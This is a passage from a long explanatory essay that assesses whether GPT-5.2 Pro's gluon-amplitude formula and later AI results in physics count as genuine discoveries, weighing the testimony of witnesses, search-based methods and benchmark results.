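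Arkani-Hamed's view falls between the two readings. He was excited by the "strikingly simple expressions" in the paper, but he called finding simple formulas "fiddly" and had long felt that it "might be automatable by computers". He thought this example "especially well-suited" to modern AI tools. He values simple formulas because they can lead physicists to deeper structures. A formula can do that whether a person, a language model or an ordinary computer program finds it, so we can infer little from his enthusiasm about how creative the model was.

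The problem suited a machine because the physicists had exact expressions for up to six gluons, so a program could immediately test any guess against them. They also had good reason to think a simpler formula existed. In a post on AI and originality, 4gravitons (2026) writes that the group suspected there was one, "as amplitudes researchers always expect".

### How independent are these witnesses?

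None of the three was a detached observer. Craig and Arkani-Hamed gave their statements for OpenAI's announcement, and Strominger is a co-author who finished the project as the company's guest.

Craig's connection with OpenAI later became closer. By November 2026 he was a visiting scientist there and had used a later OpenAI model on a problem of his own, according to Newsroom America's *Physicist Proposes Candidate Lattice Definition of the Standard Model* (2026). Earlier, six weeks after the gluon announcement, OpenAI had published *How Researchers Are Using AI to Chase a New Physics* (2026), a feature on physicists in Santa Barbara who had built a research system with its models. The feature introduces Amalia Madden, a postdoctoral researcher there. Her slides for a talk on a system of this kind, *The FERMIACC*, list Craig among the collaborators on the work. This doesn't show that OpenAI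 employed or paid him in February, but it suggests that he was already enthusiastic about such tools.

Arkani-Hamed is a colleague of Guevara's and is thanked in the preprint, which might make him generous about the result. But those ties give him no obvious reason to describe the model's contribution as something computers could automate, especially in a post promoting the model, so that description deserves more weight than his praise. The same is true of Strominger's "all psychological", which weakens a remark that would otherwise have been excellent publicity.

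Krys had no part in the work and wrote a doctoral thesis on amplitudes, so the essay is a better guide to how hard the steps were. But Krys had only the paper, the announcement and Lupsasca's thread to go on. Only the four physicists who took part in the conversations with GPT-5.2 Pro saw them, and all four have a stake in how the story sounds. Their testimony matters mainly for how the model reached the formula, since whether the formula is new and correct does not depend on their opinions.

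### A clear case of search

Other physicists have used language models for work on amplitudes that is plainly a search. *AI agents act as search tool for more efficient collider physics calculations* (Wehlen, 2026), an article in the magazine Physics World, reports on models that propose faster algorithms. *Scattering Amplitudes as Programs* (Gu and Krippendorf, 2026) describes such a system in detail.

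Gu and Krippendorf, both at Cambridge, start from a program that calculates amplitudes correctly but slowly. A coding agent, a language model that can edit and run software, proposes a changed version. A separate evaluator compares the new version's answers with trusted values. If they differ by more than about one part in a million, the version usually scores zero. Versions that pass are scored for speed or simplicity, and the system selects among them for the agent to change further. The language model, the evaluator and the goal stay fixed during a run.

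One search began with the BCFW recursion and ended with a different algorithm for amplitudes whose minus gluons are adjacent, which was on average 805 times faster in the cases tested. Another search covered twenty processes relevant to colliders and cut the arithmetic by a factor of about 48, but the running time by only about 6. For six gluons, the resulting program was still about 14 times slower than specialised code from MadGraph, a standard package.

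These programs combine ideas from several known methods, and the agents changed the mathematical form of the calculation as well as its details. So even what is plainly a search can produce something new. But Gu and Krippendorf say that expert knowledge is essential, because people have to choose the physical setting, the trusted values and a goal worth pursuing.

| | Gu and Krippendorf's searches | GPT-5.2 Pro's work on gluons |
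|---|---|---|
| Goal | A numerical score that people fixed in advance | A simpler expression, then a formula for any number of gluons |
| Testing | A separate program compared every candidate with trusted values | The small cases were available for testing; how the model used them is mostly unknown |
| Physical setting | People chose it | The model narrowed it to region R1, according to Lupsasca |
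| Result | Faster programs that passed numerical tests | A conjecture, which the internal model then proved |
| Public record | Prompts, evaluators and successive versions of the programs | No transcript |

The most important difference is in the third row. A coding agent that changed the physical setting to make its task easier would fail the evaluator's tests. GPT-5.2 Pro made roughly that kind of change, and the physicists accepted the easier problem because it was still interesting.

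### How large would the search have to be?

Lupsasca remembers an answer from GPT-5.2 Pro that described using a Python program to try about 5,000 possibilities. He has not said what they were. But a simple count shows that a search not much larger could find the five-gluon formula.

The formula uses only signs of brackets between neighbouring groups of gluons. Many of these brackets are equal. If one divides all the gluons into three consecutive groups A, B and C, momentum conservation gives

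$$[AB]=[BC]=[CA]$$

Each way of cutting the cyclic order into three groups therefore provides one sign. For n gluons, the number of ways is

$$\binom n3=\frac{n(n-1)(n-2)}{6}$$

which is 10 for five gluons and 20 for six.

Suppose someone guesses that the five-gluon amplitude is a product of three factors, each half the sum of two different signs. Ten signs form 45 pairs, which give 16,215 possible products if pairs can repeat. An ordinary laptop could quickly compare all of them with the known eight-term expression. For six gluons, with four factors and 190 pairs, there are about 56 million products. That is still manageable, and anyone who already had the five-gluon answer would know which products to try first.

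Krys rejects the idea that GPT-5.2 Pro was only a "more sophisticated calculator". Computer algebra software can do such simplifications, but the user has to know which manipulations to apply, in what order, and how to group the terms. This objection is fair if the model worked through the algebra, but a program that tests finished products against numerical values avoids the algebra. Other researchers had also automated part of this work with more specialised tools. Gu and Krippendorf cite Cheung, Dersy and Schwartz, who trained a neural network to simplify expressions made of spinor brackets.

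But the search succeeds only if someone first restricts the momenta. Four gluons are enough to show this. In the earlier example with z values of 0, 3 and 1, the signs of [12], [23], [34] and [41] are −, −, + and +, and the amplitude is −1. A product of two factors can equal −1 only if one factor contains two minus signs and the other two plus signs. The factors must therefore be

$$\tfrac12(\mathrm{sg}_{12}+\mathrm{sg}_{23})\quad\text{and}\quad\tfrac12(\mathrm{sg}_{34}+\mathrm{sg}_{41})$$

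In the example from outside region R1, the amplitude is also −1, but the signs are −, +, + and −. There the factors would have to be

$$\tfrac12(\mathrm{sg}_{12}+\mathrm{sg}_{41})\quad\text{and}\quad\tfrac12(\mathrm{sg}_{23}+\mathrm{sg}_{34})$$

No single product can do both, so a program searching for one that works for all momenta would fail no matter how fast it ran.

The choice of R1 is therefore better evidence of invention than the search that followed it, provided that the idea came from GPT-5.2 Pro. Even this choice could have come from trial and error. Each of the five gluons has a positive or negative weight w, and the weights can't all have the same sign because they add up to zero. The signs therefore divide the gluons into two groups. Reversing every sign gives the same division, so there are only 15 to try. Five of them separate one gluon from the rest, as R1 does, and the other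 ten separate two from three. A program could test them all, but someone would first have to think of dividing the gluons this way.

### A new formula or a new theory

Equation 39 is a result within Yang–Mills theory, which Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills proposed in 1954, and does not change that theory. The physicists' recursion already determined the amplitude for any number of gluons, so a computer with enough time could have calculated each case without Equation 39.

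Gu and Krippendorf treat different ways of calculating an amplitude as different programs for the same theory. In those terms, GPT-5.2 Pro found a far shorter program for region R1. For ten gluons, this program multiplies eight simple factors, while the expression Guevara worked out by hand for six gluons already had 32 terms.

That is still knowledge nobody had. Having a rule is different from knowing what follows from it. The rules of chess, for example, determine whether White can force a win, but no one knows the answer. Craig's phrase "fundamentally new knowledge" is right if he meant that the formula was truly new, but an exaggeration if he meant new knowledge of the fundamental laws of physics.

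The phrase "new theoretical physics" is similarly ambiguous. Krys asks how AI can create "new theoretical physics" and yet not realise that someone who wants to wash a car at a carwash has to drive it there. The phrase is accurate by the profession's usual standards, since theoretical physicists mostly publish results within existing theories, but to people outside the profession it can easily sound like a new theory.

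Arkani-Hamed hopes that formulas like Equation 39 will eventually lead to new ideas about the theory itself. Parke and Taylor's formula did, but it took other people many years to develop those ideas.

### Choosing a question or answering it

Strominger, Skinner and Guevara chose the question. They found the gap in the textbook argument and decided that the amplitudes it didn't cover were worth calculating. Krys considers this the hardest part because someone had to ask whether a statement in several advanced textbooks might be wrong, and calls that a higher bar than creativity.

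Krys's test with Claude Opus 4.6, which found the gap only with a hint, helps show why. When Krys told the model that the argument had a flaw, but not where, it reasoned for much longer than with the other prompts. It considered several technical complications, then returned to the familiar exception, diagrams with loops. Krys thought the answer was better than anything Krys could have produced in a day. But knowing that a flaw existed was not enough for the model to find the gap, because it still had to work out which assumption to doubt.

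Krys doubts that current training methods can easily teach this kind of judgement, because there is little clean data to learn it from. Matt von Hippel, the physicist who writes 4gravitons, suggests something similar in the title of his post "If AI Is Bad at Originality, It's a Documentation Problem". The gluon preprint would be poor training material for this judgement because it explains the gap clearly but doesn't describe how the physicists came to suspect it.

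Models have since become much better at answering questions that physicists give them. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a test by the theorist Suvrat Raju and his colleagues. They collected unpublished results from other physicists, so the models could not have memorised them. Each result would take a leading expert about a day to work out. In September 2026 the best models solved about 60% of the problems, and soon afterwards GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90%. But experts had chosen every problem and already knew that it had an answer.

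A later calculation of amplitudes had the same limitation. In August 2026, von Hippel challenged AI developers to solve an open problem in the field at a cost that an ordinary academic could afford. One of the problems was to calculate a six-particle amplitude at nine loops in a supersymmetric relative of the gluon theory, where people had reached eight loops. 张 (2026) reports in *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算*, written for the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, that Anthropic's Claude finished the calculation within days. Its operators gave it a one-sentence description of the problem and then asked only for progress reports.

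Claude used a method that Dixon and others had developed, which starts with a large set of candidate functions and eliminates those that violate physical requirements. It did the calculation in two independent ways, and more than 100,000 coefficients agreed. Dixon confirmed the result. This process of elimination was a search in the ordinary sense, and it went well beyond what people had managed. The newspaper's editors commented that AI had worked within a framework that people had built and was not yet a source of new questions or models.

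Their description also fits the gluon work, except that one of the smaller questions within the main one, "Is there a region where this becomes simple?", may have come from GPT-5.2 Pro. A physicist would get credit for raising that question, though less than for finding the gap in the textbook argument.

### Guessing a pattern or proving it

According to the summary of Krohn's podcast episode, GPT-5.2 Pro presented its formula for any number of gluons as the "obvious generalization". The formula was nearly obvious by then, because the pattern in the short expressions for three to six gluons is easy to see. Most specialists could probably have guessed it from those four expressions, but they did not have them, and getting them was harder than making the guess.

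An obvious guess can still be wrong. Straight lines joining every pair of points on a circle divide it into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces for one to five points. Doubling again would give 32 pieces for six points, but the maximum is 31. The doubling pattern fits the first five cases, and GPT-5.2 Pro had only four cases to work from.

The proof is a different kind of achievement because it covers every number of gluons. Gu and Krippendorf's evaluators only check that two programs agree at a limited set of test points, and no number of such checks would have proved Equation 39 for all n. The internal model had to find a reason why the complicated terms vanish. The reason it found was an identity about the spread of weighted numbers, which at first seems to have little to do with gluons.

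Krys was more impressed by the proof than by the simplification. Krys estimates having less than a 5% chance of finding the proof without strong help, and thinks it would probably take a team of very experienced researchers. The proof combines knowledge from what Krys calls the "nooks and crannies" of the field. Krys does not fully follow the part of the argument that uses the identity, so this is a judgement of how hard the proof looks to a trained reader, and Guevara or Skinner might have found it easier.

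Even so, the proof may have come from a search. Krys suspects that the model made several attempts in parallel and another model chose among them. If so, the process was close to Gu and Krippendorf's system, but with arguments in place of programs. The main difference is that a program can be scored automatically by running it, while something has to judge whether a half-finished proof is making progress. Much of a mathematician's skill lies in that judgement, and OpenAI has not explained how its model made it.

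### Krys's argument about creativity

Krys thinks people who deny that AI is creative are using a standard that human scientists would fail. Researchers get results by connecting facts and methods that others have found, not by inventing them from nothing, and a result seems more creative when the things it connects are further apart. Krys's example is Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem by connecting two areas of mathematics, elliptic curves and modular forms. On this view, one should compare a model with people and ask how far apart the ideas it connects are.

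Asking how far apart the connected ideas were is a better test than asking whether the model "really" creates, because it can be applied to particular steps. Extending four similar lines to a fifth connects things that were already side by side. The proof connects ideas that were further apart: the gluon recursion, an identity from elementary statistics, and an old method for tracking the order of events. It remains unclear whether the physicists had already used that old method in their own derivation. If they had, the ideas were closer together than they appear.

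Krys also thinks they would probably have missed the flaw in the textbook argument, even with the hint given to Claude Opus 4.6, and doubts that most fellow students would have done better. Krys writes that anyone who calls the model's answer mere recall must therefore accept that "none but the brightest PhD students are capable of creativity".

That doesn't follow, because a student may fail at this problem and still have original ideas about another. The breadth of the model's training data also gave it an advantage unrelated to creativity. Krys had not come across Klein space during the doctorate, whereas a large language model has probably been trained on many papers that use it. The comparison shows that the task was hard for a specialist, but a task can be hard because it requires originality, wide knowledge or patience.

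Krys recalls that sceptics treated chess as a model of human ingenuity until the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then dismissed it as raw computing power. Krys sees this as unfairly changing the standard, and asks sceptics to commit to a definition of creativity in advance. Madden's slides summarise Deep Blue's method as "Search everything, evaluate with human knowledge". The sceptics did change their standard, but partly because Deep Blue had shown that a machine could win at chess without thinking about it as people do.

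Krys calls the gluon paper a personal "Move 37" moment. The name refers to a move that Google DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Commentators at first suspected a mistake, but many people later called the move creative. AlphaGo found it by searching through possible continuations of the game, using neural networks to suggest promising moves and judge positions.

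## Was this AI's first discovery in physics?

Lupsasca told the Harvard Gazette that the gluon result was "the first significant discovery in theoretical physics" done by an AI. This claim is easier to defend than looser versions of it. The word "theoretical" excludes a 2025 experiment at Emory University, in which a neural network helped physicists correct accepted ideas about a plasma, and "significant" excludes a theory paper from late 2025 whose author credited its main idea to GPT-5. The claim is still open to dispute, because in November 2026 many physicists still saw no major discovery in their subject that they would credit to AI.

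### Where the claim comes from

The Harvard Gazette quotes Lupsasca's sentence as the lesson for readers without a physics doctorate. The Gazette itself writes more modestly that theoretical physics "appears to have gained a little something too". The article's subheading keeps "significant discovery" but omits "first".

OpenAI did not claim in its announcement that the result was AI's first discovery in physics. It uses the word "first" there in other senses, such as in saying that GPT-5.2 Pro "first conjectured" the formula. Lupsasca wrote the post, so he could have included the claim.

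Bishop (2026) went further, describing the formula as "a first for AI-generated scientific discoveries" in the summary of *OpenAI GPT-5.2 Derives New Theoretical Physics Result in Landmark AI Discovery*, an article for the website Blockchain.News. This wording drops "significant" and "theoretical", and widens physics to all of science. The broader claim is false, since in 2020, for example, researchers at MIT reported that a neural network had picked out halicin, a compound that kills many drug-resistant bacteria. In the article's opening sentence, Bishop makes the narrower claim that no AI had publicly proposed an original formula in theoretical physics that people then verified. It isn't clear whether Bishop took the idea of a "first" from Lupsasca.

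### What would count as a discovery?

Physicists have no official test for a discovery, but a few conditions are nearly essential. The result has to be new, correct and more than routine, since anyone can get a new and correct answer by changing a number in an old calculation. The main idea should have come from the AI for the discovery to be the AI's. The result should tell us something about nature or physical theories, and not only about mathematics, to count as physics. Specialists should also value it, which is the closest thing to a test of its significance.

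A discovery doesn't require a proof, and even a guess can be a great one. *Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026) gives the example of Robert Laughlin, who in 1983 wanted to explain the fractional quantum Hall effect, a strange behaviour of electrons in a strong magnetic field. No computer could calculate it directly, so Laughlin guessed a wavefunction with the right symmetry, which won him a Nobel Prize. GPT-5.2 Pro's contribution was also a guess, and that alone doesn't disqualify it. But Laughlin's guess explained something experimenters had measured, which Equation 39 cannot do.

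The condition about the main idea is the hardest to apply because a discovery usually contains several ideas. In the gluon work, people found the gap in the textbook argument, and the models supplied the formula, its proof, and perhaps the region where the formula holds.

### Four candidates from 2025

In *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2025), Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari used a program to design instruments for measuring gravitational waves, the tiny ripples in spacetime from colliding black holes. The program started from a large network of lasers, mirrors and other optical parts, and adjusted their settings to make a simulated detector more sensitive. Some of the resulting layouts looked nothing like human designs. The best would let a detector observe a volume of space up to 50 times larger for certain signals, by reaching about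 3.7 times as far.

The layouts were new, and the physicists learned unfamiliar measurement techniques by working out why the layouts were so good. But they are designs for instruments, and the main evidence that they work comes from simulations. The program also optimised for a numerical goal that people had set, so some would not call it an AI. Lupsasca's word "theoretical" fairly excludes this work.

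The Emory result is the stronger rival. In *Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas*, Wentao Yu and colleagues (2025) studied small solid particles floating in an electrically charged gas. The particles push and pull on one another through the gas, and these forces don't have to be equal and opposite, because the particles also exchange momentum with the gas. The researchers filmed the particles in three dimensions and trained a neural network to infer the forces from their motion. The network treated drag, outside forces and the forces between particles separately.

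The forces the network inferred accounted for the particles' motion very accurately. The researchers also used them to work out each particle's mass in two independent ways, and the answers agreed. They then found that, contrary to two common assumptions, a particle's charge was not simply proportional to its radius and the distance over which its force faded depended on its size. These findings concern real matter, so they are more clearly physics than anything in the gluon preprint. But people chose the network's structure and recognised that its output contradicted the textbooks, so it is harder to credit the machine with the discovery.

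Stephen Hsu's paper is the closest precedent, because it is theoretical and its main idea came from a language model. Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University, published it in *Physics Letters B* in late 2025. He presented it as probably the first theoretical physics article with a main idea from an AI, before Lupsasca claimed a similar first.

Hsu's paper asks whether one can change quantum mechanics so that the law of evolution depends on the state of the system, without contradicting relativity. Observers in relativity disagree about which distant events are simultaneous, so there are many ways to slice spacetime into successive moments, and a consistent theory must give the same final state for all of them. In ordinary quantum theory this requires

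$$[\mathcal H(x),\mathcal H(y)]=0$$

for any two points x and y too far apart for light to travel between them. Here 𝓗(x) is the energy density at x, and the bracket is the difference between applying the two operators in one order and in the other. GPT-5 suggested applying this approach to the modified theories, where the condition gains extra terms because the energy density now depends on the state.

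Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, called the paper an example of "science slop". He objected that the condition does not really test what it was supposed to. Physicists had also known since about 1990 that simple theories of this type tend to allow signals faster than light, so it is debatable how much the paper added. The paper had passed peer review, which the gluon preprint had not done when Lupsasca made his claim, but that did not settle whether the paper's result was a discovery.

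The last candidate is GPT-5's reproduction of Lupsasca's black-hole symmetries. Lupsasca had already published them, so this was not a new discovery. It is evidence of the model's ability if the model had not seen his paper, though it succeeded only after a warm-up problem.

| Candidate | New and correct? | More than routine? | Mainly the machine's idea? | About physics? | Valued by specialists? |
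|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave detectors | New; tested mainly in simulation | Yes | The layouts, but not the goal | Instrument design | Yes |
| Forces in dusty plasma | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes, about real matter | Yes |
| Hsu's paper | Disputed | Disputed | Yes, according to Hsu | Yes | Published, then criticised |
| Black-hole symmetries | Correct but not new | Yes | The solution, after a warm-up | Yes | As a test of the model |
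| Gluon formula | Yes | The proof more than the guess | The formula and proof, but not the question | Theory only, in Klein space | By a small group |

Among the theoretical candidates, only the gluon formula is clearly both new and correct, which is a good reason to take Lupsasca's wording seriously. But an earlier, less publicised result may also qualify, since physicists have used machine learning for many years. Calling the formula "significant" is harder to defend, because so far it has mattered mainly to a few specialists, and its largest extension, to gravitons, came from the same authors.

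### The Yang–Mills proof

In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions. This theory describes gluons without quarks, so the proof concerns the same particles as the February preprint, but on a very different scale. The theory's predictions agreed with collider experiments, but theorists had no proof that their calculations rested on a consistent mathematical theory. Those calculations produce infinities at very short distances, which theorists need special techniques to remove.

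The question is half of a problem for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars in 2000, one of seven such prizes. *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, by Jaffe and Witten, is the official statement of the problem. The other half is to prove that there is a "mass gap", meaning that the particles gluons form when they clump together all weigh more than some minimum amount, even though gluons themselves have no mass. That half was still open in late November.

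David Gross, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on the strong force, led the committee of outside experts that examined the proof. According to Huxiu's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026), a Chinese article on AI and physics, the committee released the proof's code on 10 November and confirmed that it had passed the proof checker Lean. The members admitted that they had needed AI to digest the code and did not fully understand the argument. The 1,147-page written version came out on 25 November.

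The committee accepted the proof but said in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which it rests. Huxiu notes that mathematicians had mapped out a rough route in the 1980s. The complaint bears on how much of the main idea came from the machine. The gluon preprint did better on credit because it acknowledged the earlier work.

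Huxiu also reports that critics object to calling the result half of the prize problem, because they say the official description rules out the weak kind of existence that the model proved. Their objection is to what OpenAI calls the theorem and doesn't affect whether it is true.

The Yang–Mills proof was much harder to obtain than the gluon formula and answered a much better-known question. Its weakness as a physics discovery is that it did not change what physicists believe about gluons, since experiments had convinced them decades earlier that the theory was right. According to Huxiu's *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), a Chinese retelling of Kagan-Kans's interviews, Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin dismissed the proof as tidying up for the mathematically fastidious and said that physicists did not care. His reaction is a little harsh, since knowing that a theory is consistent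 is different from knowing that its approximations work.

Anthropic announced two results about black holes on 17 November that have a similar limitation. The first concerns a 1983 finding by Stephen Hawking and Don Page that a hot gas in a certain curved spacetime should suddenly turn into a black hole at a critical temperature. Physicists can translate this into a question about a quantum theory without gravity on the spacetime's boundary. A calculation set out in 2003 would determine whether the change is abrupt there too, but it was so laborious that nobody had finished it. Several copies of Claude worked through it, repeating each step independently, and found that the change is abrupt.

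For the second result, Claude used a method from the study of how densely spheres can be packed to find the exact upper limit on the mass of the lightest black hole in a universe with two dimensions of space. Lean confirmed the proof. Both results are about gravity, so they are closer to physics than the Yang–Mills proof. But according to Huxiu, Anthropic acknowledges that neither directly describes our universe. The gluon formula doesn't directly describe our universe either.

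### Craig's definition of the Standard Model

The most impressive later result about real particles comes from *A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions* (Craig, 2026), which offers a "candidate" definition of the Standard Model, the theory of all known elementary particles and every force except gravity. Craig, by then a visiting scientist at OpenAI, worked on it with GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model.

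The theory could succeed without a definition because physicists mostly calculate with it by starting from particles that barely interact and adding corrections. This method does not fully specify the theory. A standard remedy is to replace continuous spacetime with a grid of points, called a lattice. This works very well for the strong force. The weak force is harder because it treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently, and putting such particles on a lattice in the obvious way produces unwanted extra copies of them.

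Theorists found a way to remove the copies in the 1990s, but it left another problem. To calculate anything, one has to sum over all possible configurations of the matter particles for each configuration U of the force fields. The rule for that sum contains an undetermined phase φ:

$$\mathcal D[\psi]\,\mathcal D[\bar\psi]=e^{i\varphi(U)}\prod_k dc_k\prod_l d\bar c_l$$

The symbols ψ and ψ̄ stand for the matter fields, and the c's are the integration variables. One must choose φ consistently for every U. If the force fields change gradually and return to where they started, the choice of φ must return to itself as well. It must also respect gauge invariance, the symmetry underlying the theory of these forces.

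Martin Lüscher solved this for the simplest kind of force, which includes electromagnetism. His method gradually shrinks the field to zero, which can fail for the weak and strong forces because different parts of their field strength shrink at different rates. Craig instead reconstructs a smooth field from the values on the original grid, samples it on finer and finer grids, and compares the rules for neighbouring grids. Adding up the differences determines the phase on the original grid.

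Specialists took notice quickly. Witten (2026), in *A Note On Lattice Definition of Gauge Theories With Chiral Fermions*, writes that Craig "overcame the difficulties" with "several new ideas", and describes a variant that works for a wider range of theories. The variant could in principle run on a computer, but the usual method of random sampling fails because the quantities it would need to treat as probabilities are not always positive. *Simulating a chiral gauge theory* (2026) more cautiously describes Craig's work as an AI-assisted proof that would be a breakthrough "if validated".

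Witten, one of the most respected theorists alive, wrote a paper on the same problem within weeks, which is better evidence of importance than anything specialists have written about Equation 39. But this work is harder to call an AI's discovery, because Craig is the only author and Witten credits the new ideas to him. A paper on Raju's test of AI agents cites Craig's work as a case of experts using agents in their research, and separately lists problems that agents solved by themselves. Unless Craig or OpenAI shows which ideas came from Astra, the condition that the idea come from the machine remains unmet.

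| Candidate | New and correct? | More than routine? | Mainly the machine's idea? | About physics? | Valued by specialists? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang–Mills proof | Yes | Yes | Largely, but it builds on earlier human work | Mostly mathematics | The committee accepted it; many physicists shrugged |
| Claude's black-hole results | Yes | Yes | The solutions, but not the questions | Yes, but in simplified universes | Too early to tell |
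| Craig's lattice definition | New; Witten accepts it, others await validation | Yes | Unclear | Yes, though without new predictions | Yes, strongly |
| Raju's test problems | Minor new results; 49 of 50 correct | No | The solutions, but not the questions | Yes | As a test |

### Fifty unpublished problems

Early results from Suvrat Raju's test already looked good for the models. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, in which GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems. More than thirty physicists contributed problems from areas including fluids, cosmology and particle physics. Five were about scattering amplitudes, the subject of the gluon preprint.

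The physicists use the term "turn-the-crank" for problems that extend an existing result with known techniques. A typical one was to take a published calculation about black holes in a five-dimensional spacetime and find the four-dimensional answer. This required finding the paper, adapting its equations and solving them numerically without making errors at the endpoints, where the equations become singular. One of the physicists behind the original calculation needed about a day. Two of the weaker models used the five-dimensional formulas without adapting them.

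Each model worked without hints, once with access to the web and once without:

| Model | Solved with web access | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

The small differences between the two columns suggest that the models had memorised much of the research literature. Chandra and colleagues ran each test only once, so small gaps between models mean little. Astra's score rose after the physicists looked into its apparent mistakes and found that in several cases Astra was right and the expert's solution was wrong. The one problem it missed was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and solving it required reading the question loosely.

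Other tests had given a very different impression. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 32% on CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems. Sous and colleagues at Yale had physicists regrade such tests and concluded that many apparent failures came from faulty questions or answer keys.

The answers were technically new, and some might have been publishable, but solving these problems is not the same as making 49 discoveries. The organisers had told contributors to publish anything important themselves, which excluded the candidates for real discoveries.

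Extending the pattern from six gluons to any number looks like routine calculation, and by October a model could do that sort of work reliably for less than three dollars a problem. When a problem is too hard, a good researcher finds an easier one that is just as interesting, and in Chandra and colleagues' experience agents are "not adept" at this. Restricting the gluon amplitude to region R1 was such a move. If GPT-5.2 Pro thought of it without a hint, the model did in January what these physicists rarely saw stronger models do months later. That makes Lupsasca's account more interesting, but also a little harder to accept without the transcript.

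### Has AI made a major discovery yet?

Chandra and colleagues write that autonomous agents "have not achieved a notable breakthrough" in theoretical physics. This doesn't directly contradict Lupsasca, because GPT-5.2 Pro was not working autonomously. But their examples of experts using agents in research are Craig's paper and two others, not the gluon preprint.

The view reported in November, according to Huxiu's retelling of the interviews by Kagan-Kans, was that nobody had yet credited AI with a major physics discovery and that the Yang–Mills proof came closest. The retelling doesn't mention the gluon formula. The omission is not a judgment on the formula, and a journalist in November had much larger recent results to write about. Still, one would expect such an account to mention the formula if specialists had come to regard it as a significant discovery.

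None of the physicists in the retelling names an existing AI discovery as a counterexample, but they disagree about how long that will remain true. Matthew Schwartz of Harvard, who had hundreds of agents working at once, expects AI to take most of the creative steps and write whole papers on its own by the summer of 2027. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, says physicists he knows estimate that their field is 6 to 12 months behind mathematics. Daniel Harlow of MIT is less sure, because a computer can check a proof but nothing similar can certify a theory of quantum gravity.

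Schwartz met stronger opposition in a debate covered by Physics World. Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, replied that asking good questions is the essence of physics and is still "100% our domain". He also argued that language models give the consensus answer, whereas the best physicists depart from it. The gluon work supports his first point, since people found the question. It fits the second less well, because a model trained on textbooks that give these amplitudes as zero found a formula for them, although only after people had told it where to look.

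Another obstacle is that physics needs evidence from nature. Marcela Carena, who directs the Perimeter Institute in Canada, points out that a theory can be perfectly consistent without describing nature (Chang, 2026, in *Определена отрасль знаний, где ИИ бессилен*, a Russian translation of a New York Times article). In a paper of 25 November, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, who works at Stanford and OpenAI, proposed a quantum theory of gravity and credited several calculations and proofs to months of exchanges with GPT-6 Astra. Some people online announced that AI had found a theory of everything. According to Huxiu, other physicists replied that the paper postpones or assumes the hardest steps, and no experiment can currently settle whether the theory is correct.

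If only a new theory of gravity counted as a discovery, nearly everything that human theorists publish would be excluded too. The blog 4gravitons suggests a more ordinary standard in its discussion of Claude's nine-loop amplitude calculation, which cost about $1,000. It calls the calculation "a significant next step in an ongoing research program", but adds that it is little evidence of whether AI can make field-defining breakthroughs. The same description fits the gluon formula, which was the next step in a line of work that Witten began.
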